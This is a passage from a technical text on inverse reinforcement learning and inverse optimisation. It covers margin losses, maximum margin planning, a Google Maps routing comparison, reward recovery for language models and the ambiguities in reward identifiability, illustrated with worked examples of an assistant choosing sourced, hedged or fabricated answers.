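*Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) reviews a field that infers from decisions the objective that would make them optimal. Early work in that field started from the same condition. The condition is too weak on its own, because a reward of zero everywhere satisfies it (0 ≥ 0). *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for rewards of the form w·φ, where φ lists the features of an action and w gives their weights. Setting every weight to zero satisfies the inequality against every alternative but expresses no preference.

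### The margin loss

The usual remedy is to require the observed action to win by a set amount. Write m(a*, a) for that amount, with m(a*, a*) = 0 and a positive value for every other action. The condition becomes R̂(x, a*) ≥ R̂(x, a) + m(a*, a), which a reward of zero everywhere no longer satisfies. The margin loss measures how far a model falls short of this:

loss = maxₐ [ R̂(x, a) + m(a*, a) ] − R̂(x, a*)

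The bracket adds a margin m to the score of each alternative action, and the maximum selects the highest value. The loss then subtracts the score of the observed action, a*. Since the maximum also includes a*, with no margin added, the loss can't be negative. It is zero only when a* scores at least m higher than every alternative.

Suppose that the expert gave the sourced answer about the bridge and that the margin is 1 for both alternatives. A model that scores everything zero has a loss of 1. The true rewards are 1.0 for the sourced answer, 0.6 for the hedge and −1.0 for the fabrication. Adding the margin raises the hedge to 1.6, so the true reward function has a loss of 0.6. This happens because the hedge is only 0.4 worse than the sourced answer, while the margin requires a gap of 1. Multiplying all three rewards by 2.5 widens the gap to 1 and brings the loss to zero. But scores of 1,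 0 and 0 also have zero loss, although they rate the hedge and the fabrication as equally bad.

The choice of margin therefore influences the gaps between the learned scores. A margin of 0.4 for the hedge and 2.0 for the fabrication would match the true reward exactly, but choosing those numbers requires already knowing the reward. An easier option is to set larger margins for actions that differ more from the observed one.

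It makes sense to base the margin on how bad each mistake would be, because the loss is at least as large as the margin for the action the model scores highest. Call that action â. Its score is at least that of a*, so its score plus its margin exceeds the score of a* by at least m(a*, â), and the loss is at least that large. With a margin of 1 for every alternative, the average loss is therefore at least the fraction of contexts in which the model would choose differently from the expert. If the margin were the true reward lost by taking a instead of a*, and the expert always chose the best action, the average loss would be an upper bound on regret.

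### Slack and regularisation

Sometimes no reward satisfies the condition on every example. Suppose that four experts answered the bridge question, three with a sourced answer and one with a hedge. No set of scores can put each of these answers above the other. The standard solution is to give each example i a slack variable ξᵢ ≥ 0, which is the amount by which it may miss its margin:

minimise ‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to R̂(xᵢ, aᵢ*) ≥ R̂(xᵢ, a) + m(aᵢ*, a) − ξᵢ for every i and a

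Here w stands for the adjustable weights of the reward model and C is the price of slack. For any given weights, the smallest slack that example i can get away with is exactly its margin loss. The constraints can therefore be dropped, and the learner minimises ‖w‖² plus C times the total loss. With a high C and a margin of 1, the best fit to the four experts puts the sourced answer 1 above the hedge. The three examples with sourced answers then have no loss and the fourth has a loss of 2. (Slack tolerates a disagreement between experts without explaining it, whereas other methods model how people come to choose differently.)

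The ‖w‖² term is a regulariser, which favours some rewards over others that fit the data about equally well. Without it, the scores could grow without limit, since a reward that meets all the margins still meets them after doubling. Chan and colleagues describe the same design for inverse optimisation in general. Classical methods require the observed decision to be exactly optimal, while data-driven ones penalise violations and add a term for whatever else the modeller wants from the parameters. In classical methods, the corresponding term is usually the parameters' distance from an earlier estimate.

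### Sequences of actions

In a Markov decision process, the observed action should have the highest long-run value, but it need not have the highest immediate reward. Ng and Russell's linear programme applies the idea of a margin to these long-run values. Write Q(s, a) for the long-run reward of taking action a in state s and then following the expert's policy. In Arora and Doshi's account, the programme looks for the reward function that makes the expert's action optimal in every state and maximises

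Σₛ [ Q(s, a*) − max Q(s, a) over a ≠ a* ] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

The first sum adds up how much the Q-value of the expert's action exceeds the next-best action's, and the second term penalises large rewards. The problem is linear because Q is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights fixed by the expert's policy and the transition rule. The programme also needs a cap on the size of the rewards, since doubling every reward would double the whole objective. It takes as input the expert's complete policy, with an action for every state, but a recording usually shows only the states the expert visited.

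Abbeel and Ng's method works from such recordings. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s, a) = w·φ(s, a). The long-run reward of a policy π is then

V(π) = w·μ(π), with μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The vector μ(π), called the policy's feature expectations, holds the expected discounted total of each feature. For a driver, these totals might be minutes on the road and tolls paid, and averaging over recorded trips gives an estimate of them. Gammelli and colleagues show that if a policy's totals lie within ε of the expert's, and the weights have length at most 1, then the two policies' long-run rewards differ by at most ε, whatever the weights are. A learner that matches the totals therefore performs about as well as the expert, even if it has the wrong weights.

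The algorithm keeps a list of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. In each round, it looks for weights of length at most 1 under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest possible amount t. If t is no more than ε, it stops. Otherwise, it computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list.

Geometrically, t is the distance from the expert's totals to the nearest mixture of the policies on the list. Suppose a driver takes the toll road on half the days, and the list contains one policy that always takes it and another that never does. No weights make the driver better than both policies, so t is zero and the search ends. Tossing a coin each morning to choose between the two policies matches the driver's totals, although neither policy does so alone.

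Arora and Doshi note that the number of recordings this method needs depends on the number of features, not the size of the state space. They also repeat Abbeel and Ng's warning that matching the totals may not yield an accurate reward. This matters a great deal in value learning, where the reward is meant to be used in other surroundings, though it matters little when the goal is only to match the expert's performance in the same ones.

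### Maximum margin planning as an algorithm

Abbeel and Ng's search can also end with all weights at zero. As Gammelli and colleagues explain, this can happen when the expert is imperfect and no weights make the expert's policy better than all the others. Maximum margin planning, by Ratliff and colleagues, brings in the margin and the slack:

minimise ‖w‖² + Cξ, subject to w·μ(π*) ≥ w·μ(π) + m(π*, π) − ξ for each alternative policy π

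The margin between two policies might be the number of states in which they act differently, so a policy that differs from the demonstration in only a few states needs to score only slightly lower. Arora and Doshi add that the method treats each recorded trajectory as the solution to its own decision process, with all the processes sharing one reward function. Trips in different cities can therefore train the same weights.

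A city has far more routes than anyone could list, and each of them is an alternative. But the loss depends only on the strongest rival, and a planner can find it without a list. If the margin is a sum of small bonuses, one for each step that departs from the demonstration, the learner can add the bonuses to the step rewards and run an ordinary route planner. Training then repeats three steps for each demonstration:

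1. Plan: find the best route under the current reward with the bonuses added.
2. Compare: subtract the features of the demonstrated route from those of the planned route.
3. Update: move the weights a small step against the difference, w ← w − η [ φ(planned) − φ(demonstrated) ], where η is the step size.

When the planned route is the demonstrated one, the difference is zero and the weights stay as they are. (A version with the regulariser also shrinks the weights slightly at each update.)

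Suppose a driver takes a 20-minute route without tolls, although a 15-minute route with one toll is available. The features are the negative of the travel time in minutes and the negative of the number of tolls, so the demonstrated route has φ = (−20, 0) and the alternative has φ = (−15, −1). The margin is 1, the weights start at (1, 1) and the step size is 0.1.

| Round | Weights w | Demonstrated route | Alternative plus margin | Loss |
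|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −20 | −16 + 1 = −15 | 5 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1.1) | −10 | −8.6 + 1 = −7.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | (0, 1.2) | 0 | −1.2 + 1 = −0.2 | 0 |

In the first two rounds, the planner returns the toll road. The toll road's features minus those of the demonstrated route are (5, −1), so each update lowers the weight on time by 0.5 and raises the weight on tolls by 0.1. In the third round, the demonstrated route has the highest score by 1.2, which is more than the margin, so learning stops.

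The learned reward reproduces the driver's choice but gives no weight to time, so a three-hour route without tolls scores zero, the same as the 20-minute one. The weight on time reached zero because the two routes differed by five minutes and one toll, so each update moved the weight on time five times as far as the weight on tolls.

Regularisation changes the fitted weights, sometimes for the worse. The smallest weights that satisfy the margin are about (−0.19, 0.04), and the negative weight on journey time implies that the driver likes long journeys. The driver chose the slower route, so liking long journeys explains the choice as well as disliking tolls does. If the regulariser keeps the weights close to the starting guess of (1, 1), the result is about (0.04, 1.19), which makes a toll as bad as 31 extra minutes.

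A second trip helps much more. Suppose the same driver later pays a toll to save 30 minutes. If both trips must satisfy the margin, either regulariser gives weights of (0.08, 1.4), which makes a toll as bad as 17.5 extra minutes. The two choices show only that avoiding a toll is worth between 5 and 30 minutes to this driver, and the choice of the midpoint comes from the margin and the regulariser together.

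This also works when the reward model is not linear. Arora and Doshi describe a successor method, LEARCH (short for "learn to search"), which lowers the reward along the planned route where it departs from the demonstration, raises it along the demonstrated route, and then extends these changes to places with similar features. With a neural network as the reward model, the same comparison gives the training gradient, in which segments shared by both routes cancel out.

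### The same loss on action values

Deep Q-learning from demonstrations applies the margin loss to action values instead of rewards. It builds on Q-learning, which *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hassani, Hallaji and colleagues, 2024) summarises as background. Here Q(s, a) is the long-run reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. After each step, the learner moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward it received, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. In deep Q-learning, a neural network estimates Q.

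The version with demonstrations begins with recordings of an expert that include the rewards, and adds to the usual training error on those recordings the term

maxₐ [ Q(s, a) + m(a*, a) ] − Q(s, a*)

Recordings contain no information about actions the expert never took. The network's estimate for such an action may be much too high, and the maximum over a′ then spreads the error to earlier states. Ordinary Q-learning corrects the estimate by trying the action, and Gammelli and colleagues note that it is guaranteed to converge only if it tries every action in every state repeatedly. The margin term pushes the estimates for untried actions below the estimate for the expert's action, which gives the system a sensible policy before it has tried any actions itself.

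In the earlier example where a hedge led to a source, hedging first earned 1.5 in the long run, compared with 1.0 for a sourced answer. An expert's choice to hedge there is good evidence about the action value Q, but misleading about the immediate reward.

The margin can also conflict with the recorded rewards. In this example, the true gap in Q is 0.5, so a margin of 0.8 requires a larger gap than the rewards support, and the two parts of the training error push the estimate in different directions.

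Action values don't directly provide a reward function for use in new surroundings, but a method by Klein and colleagues, which Arora and Doshi describe, learns both together. It represents the action value as w·μ(s, a), where μ(s, a) contains the feature totals that follow from taking action a in state s. It then trains a classifier to pick the expert's action by this score. The learned weights w are also the weights of the reward.

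### A comparison on Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compares maximum margin planning with other methods at what the researchers believed was the largest published scale to date. The task was to suggest the routes that people would choose. The researchers represented the world's roads as a decision process with about 200 million states, where each state is a road segment and each action is a turn. For demonstrations, they used de-identified trips that people took with the app's navigation over two weeks. They removed trips with loops, poor GPS data or unusual length, and split the rest by date into training and evaluation sets. The average drive covered 9.7 km and about 100 road segments.

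Learning a reward was more practical than copying the drivers' turns because the right turn depends on the destination. A table of turns would need an entry for every pair of location and destination. The reward for a road segment is the same wherever the trip ends, apart from an adjustment at the destination. The company can therefore compute each segment's reward once, store it, and answer each request with a fast search for the highest-scoring route.

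Training on the whole world took 1.4 GPU-years, so the researchers compared methods on nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Cologne and Manila. They counted a suggested route as correct only if it matched the driver's entire route. By this measure, the fastest route was correct for 40.3% of drives. Adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.7%. The table gives the percentage correct for four kinds of learned reward: a linear model, a neural network, a model with a separate parameter for every edge of the road graph, and the sum of the last two.

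| Method | Linear | Neural network | Parameter per edge | Network plus edge parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin (LEARCH) | 42.4 | 42.4 | 48.5 | 46.8 |
| Bayesian | 45.2 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 45.4 | 49.2 | 50.1 |
| Receding horizon | 45.5 | 46.3 | 49.3 | 50.3 |

The Bayesian and maximum entropy methods assume that drivers are more likely to take better routes, but don't always take the best one. The receding horizon method, which the researchers invented, assumes imperfect choices for the next H steps and the best route after that. With H = 0, it becomes maximum margin planning, provided that the reward includes the margin. With H = 1, it becomes the Bayesian method, and with no limit on H, it becomes an improved version of the maximum entropy method. The methods in the table therefore differ mainly in how much of a route they treat as an imperfect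 choice.

Maximum margin planning came last with every kind of reward model. With a linear reward, it did slightly worse on drives than the hand-tuned penalties, even though training started from them. It did better than the penalties on moped and scooter trips, 46.9% against 44.8%. Its best result on drives was 1.8 percentage points below the best in the table. With 360,000 evaluation trips, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* says the method did poorly because it isn't robust to noise in real data.

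Still, the kind of reward model made more difference than the loss. Replacing the linear reward with one parameter per edge improved the margin method by 6.1 points, while keeping the linear reward and replacing the margin method improved results by at most 3.1. The margin method with edge parameters also beat every other method without them. Its updates take little compute because each needs only a shortest-path search. The full maximum entropy method was slow to train, and the receding horizon method with H = 10 trained 70% faster and was slightly more accurate.

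The receding horizon method's lead over its nearest competitor is much less certain. It was 0.23 points for drives and 0.18 for two-wheelers. The study calls both differences significant, but the p-values are 0.051 and 0.122, both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The researchers used the receding horizon method with the network and edge parameters for the worldwide driving model, which matched 49.6% of routes, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned penalties. The reported 15.9% improvement is relative and corresponds to about 7 percentage points. The reported 24.1% improvement for two-wheelers, about 11 points, comes from the nine metropolitan areas because worldwide data were not available.

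These numbers measure agreement with what drivers did. Since the drivers were using navigation, some of the agreement may only show that they followed the app's earlier suggestions. The edge parameters also learned things other than preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment to cancel the error. This improves the suggested routes, but if someone corrected the map and kept the learned reward, the model would overrate the road.

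### Margins for language models

With a language model, the maximum in the margin loss is a problem. There are far too many possible answers to list, and no equivalent of a shortest-path search finds the strongest rival among them. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, compare the preferred answer with a single alternative. If Δ is the score of the preferred answer minus that of the other, and M is the margin, the loss becomes

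max(0, M − Δ)

This is weaker than the original condition, since the preferred answer only has to be better than one alternative and may be far from the best possible answer.

Patel and colleagues wanted to find out what an already trained model had learned to pursue. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model steers the training, but outsiders can't see the resulting reward. Patel and colleagues cite earlier attempts to reconstruct such rewards, including one by Joselowitz and colleagues, and object that these treat every pair of answers as equally informative. Their method, failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning, concentrates on the pairs that the current reward model gets wrong or barely gets right.

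To test it, they needed models whose training reward they knew, so they trained small language models (135 to 410 million parameters) to be less toxic, using an existing toxicity classifier's scores as the reward. They then collected 20,000 pairs of answers for each kind of model. Each pair contained two answers to the same prompt, one from before this training and one from after it, and the learner treated the later answer as preferred.

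Failure-aware training first fits a reward to all the pairs. It then marks a pair as a failure if Δ is below a threshold or, where true labels are available, if the model misclassifies an answer as toxic or non-toxic. A second component of the reward model trains only on the failures, with a larger margin. The threshold changes during training so that the model corrects obvious mistakes first and subtler ones later, and the extra weight on failures gradually decreases. The researchers also built a version with a logistic loss, which for a single pair is the Bradley–Terry loss with an adjustable scale.

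The table gives their results for Pythia-410M, the largest of the models. AUC is the probability that the learned reward ranks a randomly chosen non-toxic text above a toxic one. STARC measures the distance between the learned and true rewards after removing differences in level and scale, so lower is better.

| Loss | Pairs with extra weight | AUC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | None | 0.894 | 0.686 |
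| Margin | Failures by true labels | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Margin | Failures by small gaps | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Logistic | None | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Logistic | Failures by true labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Logistic | Failures by small gaps | 0.922 | 0.822 |

When true labels identified the failures, the learned reward ranked texts slightly better and was slightly closer to the true one. When the learner had to find the failures from small gaps, the ranking still improved, but the distance from the true reward grew considerably. Patel and colleagues write that this self-supervised version had the lowest STARC error, which contradicts their table. An auditor would need the version without labels, because they don't know the true reward.

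The pattern probably occurs because some pairs have small gaps when the two answers are about equally good. Forcing those answers apart can improve the ranking of other texts while distorting the sizes of the gaps, as the margin of 1 did for the hedge in the bridge example.

Patel and colleagues also prove that the extra constraints narrow the set of rewards that fit the data. Any constraint that excludes something does this, and the proof doesn't show that the true reward stays in the set. If the later model's answer is the more toxic one in some pair, a constraint that ranks it first excludes the true reward at every scale.

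Their practical test is more encouraging. They used the recovered rewards to train a fresh copy of a 360-million-parameter model, and its toxicity rate fell to about 6%, compared with about 9% using a reward from standard inverse reinforcement learning and 4% using the original classifier. But when few of the pairs contrasted a toxic answer with a non-toxic one, failure-aware training recovered the reward no better than the standard methods, and sometimes slightly worse.

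## What the best action leaves undetermined about the reward

Unlimited records of an expert who never makes a mistake would show the best action in every context that arises, but they wouldn't determine the reward, because many different rewards make the same actions best. Some differences between these rewards never affect a decision, while others affect one only after an option disappears or the surroundings change.

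### Scale and offsets

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best action unchanged. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) compares this to counting money in cents instead of dollars. Scores of 10, 6 and −10 for the three answers about the bridge lead to the same choices as 1.0, 0.6 and −1.0, even if an answer is unavailable or its result is uncertain.

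Scale does affect a system that chooses each answer with probability proportional to exp(R). With the true rewards, it fabricates 7.5% of the time. With every reward ten times larger, it fabricates about twice in a billion answers. Scale also matters if developers add another term to the reward, such as a penalty for slow answers, because the same penalty has less effect when the other rewards are larger.

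An offset shared by every action in a context, like the baseline in reward regression, doesn't change the best action in a single decision, but it can in a sequence. Even a constant offset can change the best policy if actions affect how long the sequence lasts. In the earlier conversation, hedging first earned 1.5 and answering at once earned 1.0. Subtracting 1 from the reward for every turn changes these totals to −0.4 and 0, so answering at once becomes the better choice.

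Amin and Singh prove that adding a constant to the reward doesn't change which policies are best in a decision process that never ends, because it adds the same total to every policy. They call ambiguity about scale and added constants "representational", and contrast it with "experimental" ambiguity, which a learner could reduce by observing the agent in other environments. For rewards that depend only on the state, they show that two rewards lead to the same best policies in every environment only if they differ by scale and a constant.

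### Potential-based shaping

If the reward can also depend on the next state s′, a much larger family of changes preserves the best policies. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The system gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole sequence, the additions sum to

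[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

All the later potentials cancel, so the return of every policy from a given state changes by the same amount, and the policies' ranking stays the same.

Engineers use shaping to speed up learning by rewarding progress. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known shaping bugs to bonuses that do not come from a potential. For example, a bonus for approaching a goal, with no matching deduction for moving away, can reward a system for going round in circles.

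In value learning, shaping makes it hard to tell means from ends. Suppose that the state after a hedge has potential 1 and every other state has potential 0. The reward for hedging rises from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, and the reward for the sourced answer that follows falls from 1.0 to 0. Hedging first still earns 1.5 in total and answering at once still earns 1.0, so an expert would behave identically under both rewards. But the shaped reward assigns all the value of hedging first to the hedge, even though most of it comes from the sourced answer under the true reward.

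This is harmless if the reward model takes the next state as an input. If users stop replying after a hedge, the conversation ends, the end state has potential 0, and the reward for hedging returns to 0.6. But a reward model that takes only the state and the action as inputs would still assign 1.5 to the hedge, because hedging always led to the same next state in training. When users stop replying, the assistant keeps hedging, with a regret of 0.4. Cao and colleagues note that in a fixed environment, you can always replace the reward with its average over next states. That average depends on the transition rule, so it may be wrong for a different one.

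Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, they showed that no other addition to the reward preserves the set of best policies, assuming that the transition dynamics are "complete". Jenner and colleagues (2022) later proved a similar result under weaker assumptions. Cao and colleagues point out that in one fixed environment, shaping does not account for all the rewards that produce the same behaviour.

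### The actions nobody chose

Shaping and offsets preserve the gaps in long-run reward between the actions available in a state, but a record of best actions doesn't determine even the order of the other actions. For the bridge question, the record shows only that the sourced answer beats both alternatives. With a margin of 1, the zero-loss scores with the smallest sum of squares are 2/3 for the sourced answer and −1/3 for both the hedge and the fabrication. Scores of 1 for the sourced answer, −5 for the hedge and 0 for the fabrication also have zero loss, but they rank the fabrication above the hedge.

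All of these models choose the sourced answer when it is available. The last two columns of the table show what happens if it isn't, perhaps because the assistant's search tool is down.

| Reward model | Sourced | Hedged | Fabricated | Choice without the sourced answer | True reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.0 | 0.6 | −1.0 | Hedge | 0 |
| Smallest scores | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | Tie | 0.8 on average, if chosen by coin toss |
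| Another perfect fit | 1 | −5 | 0 | Fabricate | 1.6 |

More demonstrations of this kind only repeat the same two inequalities. With ten possible answers, they would show which one is best but leave 362,880 possible orders for the other nine.

The best answer can also be missing in everyday use. Suppose a language model gives a sourced answer 30% of the time, a hedge 50% and a fabrication 20%, and the system draws four candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. In 24% of cases, none of the four is sourced. If sourced answers score 1, hedges −5 and fabrications 0, the system returns a fabrication about 18% of the time. With the true reward, it would do so only if all four candidates were fabrications, which happens less than 0.2% of the time.

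The spacing between rewards matters when results are uncertain. If an attempt to find a source succeeds three times in four and otherwise ends in a fabrication, its expected reward is 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × (−1.0) = 0.5. A hedge is worth 0.6, so the assistant should hedge. If a hedge were worth 0.4, it should make the attempt. When a sourced answer is certain to be available, the expert would choose it whether a hedge is worth 0.6 or 0.4.

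The same kind of gap remains for the driver who took a 20-minute route to avoid the toll on a 15-minute one. Any weights w₁ on time and w₂ on tolls with w₂ − 5w₁ ≥ 1 have zero loss. On a new trip, one toll might save 60 minutes. Under weights of (0, 1.2), paying the toll changes the reward by −1.2, so the best action is to avoid it. Under weights of (0.1, 2), paying changes the reward by 6 − 2 = 4, so the best action is to pay. The recorded trip shows only that the driver would not pay a toll to save five minutes, and recording the same choice again would not narrow the weights further.

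### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, provide a test of whether ambiguity in the data affects a given application. Write f(R) for the unlimited data that a true reward R would produce, and g(R) for what the application needs to compute. The data are sufficient if, for all rewards R₁ and R₂,

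f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

For the bridge question, f(R) is the best of the three answers. If the application needs only that answer, the data pass the test trivially. The ambiguity is therefore harmless in the original environment, provided that the fitted reward has no ties for first place and the optimiser can find the best action. If the application needs the better of the hedge and the fabrication, the data fail the test, because the true reward and the scores 1, −5 and 0 give the same value of f but different values of g.

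Skalse and colleagues also show that anything computed from an ambiguous object is at least as ambiguous. A larger network or a better loss function therefore can't determine the missing order from the same demonstrations without an added assumption. One reliable comparison between the hedge and the fabrication would settle it.

Economists encountered this problem when they used past behaviour to predict the effects of new policies. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's critique that people's decision rules change when their circumstances do.

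### How inverse optimisation chooses among the rewards that fit

Without more data, the learner has to choose one of the rewards that fit. Inverse optimisation usually treats this choice as a geometric problem. If the reward has the form w·φ, each comparison between the observed action and an alternative rules out the weights on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The remaining weights form a cone, and only the direction of w affects which action is best.

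Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, choose the circumcenter of the cone, the direction whose largest angle to any remaining direction is as small as possible. They call this largest angle, α, the uncertainty angle. Suppose the true weights have length 1 and the features of any two available actions differ by at most 1. Acting on the circumcenter then has a regret of at most sin α in any new decision if α is below 90°. If α is 90° or more, the bound is 1, the largest possible regret. They also show that, for every angle, there is a set of remaining weights for which no method can guarantee lower regret.

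In the bridge example, the three scores can serve as the weights, and requiring them to sum to zero removes the offset. The remaining rewards then fill a 120° wedge between the directions (1, 1, −2) and (1, −2, 1). Its circumcenter is (2, −1, −1), which again gives the hedge and the fabrication the same score. The uncertainty angle is 60°, so regret is guaranteed to be at most 0.87 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. Even unlimited bridge demonstrations would not improve this guarantee.

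The circumcenter is also hard to compute. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) proves that even finding the largest angle for one candidate direction is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper proposes using the incenter instead, which is the direction inside the cone farthest from its boundaries. Because the boundaries come from the data, the incenter is the choice least sensitive to small data errors, whereas the circumcenter guards against the worst possible true weights.

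If the cone has an interior, the learner can find the incenter by solving a convex problem, a type for which standard solvers work well:

minimise ‖w‖, subject to w·φ(x, a*) ≥ w·φ(x, a) + ‖φ(x, a*) − φ(x, a)‖ for every observation and alternative a

This is the margin condition again, with the margin equal to the distance between the two actions' features. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues allow slack for data that no weights can fit, which gives their augmented suboptimality loss. Written in terms of rewards instead of costs, this loss has the same form as the margin loss. They note that it becomes maximum margin planning with a particular choice of margin, features and regulariser. Removing the margin leaves the older suboptimality loss, which is minimised by setting all the weights to zero.

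The choice of centre can change the estimate a lot. The driver's two trips showed only that a toll is as bad as somewhere between 5 and 30 extra minutes, and the margin loss put it at 17.5. With only two features, the circumcenter and the incenter are both the middle direction of the cone, which makes a toll as bad as 8.6 minutes. Measuring time in hours instead raises this to 16.8 minutes, because the angles depend on the units even though the driver's choices do not. Neither the guarantee nor the robustness argument is evidence about which value is right.

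Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues compared seven methods on simulated decisions, which they motivate with the example of a shopper choosing products on a budget. Each decision consisted of six yes-or-no choices under four constraints, and the simulated expert always chose optimally. They drew ten true weight vectors at random and gave each method up to 100 decisions with different constraints. The incenter did about as well as two more elaborate methods, which fit an ellipsoidal cone instead of a circular one. These three clearly did better than the rest, including the plain circumcenter, at recovering the weights and making new decisions. The incenter took 98 seconds to compute, the circumcenter 1,323, and the two ellipsoidal methods 915 and 1,345.

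A likely reason is that the circumcenter can lie on the boundary of the cone. Besbes and colleagues show that this can lead to repeated mistakes when a system makes a series of decisions, even if it sees the expert's choice after each one. An adversary can keep offering two options that score almost equally under the circumcenter, so that the system picks the wrong one and the expert's choice rules out only a small part of the remaining weights. Total regret can therefore grow in proportion to the number of decisions T.

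One solution is to surround the weights not yet ruled out with an ellipsoidal cone and act on its centre, which lies well inside it. A high-regret mistake then also rules out a substantial part of the cone. With d features, total regret over T rounds grows no faster than d⁴ ln T, whereas the guarantees for earlier methods grew with the square root of T.

### What demonstrations in several environments add

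In the experiment with simulated shoppers, the constraints varied, and the estimated weights generally got closer to the true ones with more decisions. Changing the options also helps in the bridge example. If the sourced answer is unavailable and the expert hedges, the learner can infer that the hedge has a higher reward than the fabrication. The expert's choices from every pair of answers would reveal the full ranking.

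Gambles can reveal the spacing between rewards. Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can set the transition rule freely and watch an agent act optimally under each rule. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by letting the agent choose between two states at a time. For each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent.

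For the bridge question, the gamble is between a sourced answer and a fabrication. With the true rewards, the agent prefers the hedge when the chance of a sourced answer is 50% or 75%, and prefers the gamble at 87.5%. Continuing to halve the interval leads to 80%, the mixture that earlier had the same regret as always hedging. The experimenter can test many states at once, so the number of environments grows only with log(d/ε) for d states and accuracy ε. Testing 1,000 states to an accuracy of 0.001 takes about 30 environments.

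Amin and Singh acknowledge that an experimenter is unlikely to have this much control. If the experimenter can only choose from a fixed set of environments, they recommend picking the one guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of rewards, whatever the agent does. They prove that this method rules out nearly the same volume as the best possible strategy while needing only a logarithmic factor more environments.

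They tested the approach on mazes with 100 cells, one worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With observations from a single maze, the estimated reward for at least one cell was off by more than 5, even with the best of many combinations of maze and regulariser. They report that choosing further mazes to shrink the set of possible rewards was an effective way to identify the true one.

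Cao and colleagues obtain stronger results by assuming that the demonstrator sometimes takes worse actions, in a known pattern. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is its long-run reward, including a bonus for randomness, and λ is a known constant. How often the demonstrator takes each action then reveals the gaps in Q, which a perfect demonstrator never shows. For one environment, the rewards that fit a policy π are exactly

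R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where the sum is over next states s′ and v can be any function of the state. Changing v adds a shaping term, averaged over the next states. With 100 states and four actions in each, the policy supplies 300 independent numbers for 400 unknown rewards, so 100 remain free.

A second demonstrator with the same reward but a different discount factor can remove this freedom. Suppose each demonstrator chooses between a hedge and a sourced answer, and a hedge always leads to a sourced answer on the next turn. Let g be the immediate reward of hedging minus that of answering, and let u be the reward of the later answer. The gap in long-run reward is then g + γu. With λ = 1, a demonstrator with γ = 0.9 who hedges 62.2% of the time has a gap of 0.5, and one with γ = 0.5 who hedges 52.5% of the time has a gap of 0.1. Subtracting the second gap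 from the first gives 0.4u = 0.4, so u = 1.0 and g = −0.4, which are the true values.

Cao and colleagues prove that two different discount factors or transition rules identify the reward up to a constant, if they differ enough to separate immediate rewards from later ones. They warn that the equations can amplify errors in the estimated policies. If each gap in the example is off by 0.01, u can be off by 0.05. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.88, the same errors could make u off by 1.0.

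A deadline can replace a second environment, because the demonstrator's behaviour changes as time runs out. Cao and colleagues show that a learner who knows the final reward can use these changes to identify a reward that stays constant over time. For example, a horizon of d + 1 steps is enough if every action has only one possible result, the demonstrator can stay in the starting state, and every other state can be reached from there within d moves.

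*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition, on the rank of a matrix, for identifying the reward from several experts' data. It also gives conditions under which the data are enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment even though the reward remains ambiguous.

These results hold only if the demonstrators share one reward. Suppose that the less patient demonstrator in the hedging example values a hedge 0.2 more than the other does. That demonstrator's gap is then 0.3 instead of 0.1, and the same subtraction gives u = 0.5 and g = 0.05. The learner would infer that a hedge is better in itself than a sourced answer, although both demonstrators think it is worse.

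## What happens when the observed action is not the best one

Most of the methods so far treat the observed action as the best one available, allowing for occasional exceptions. But people get tired, misjudge traffic and repeat the same mistakes for years. If their mistakes are random, the best action should still appear more often than any other, and a learner with enough data may be able to find it, depending on the loss function.

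### Fisher consistency and the margin loss

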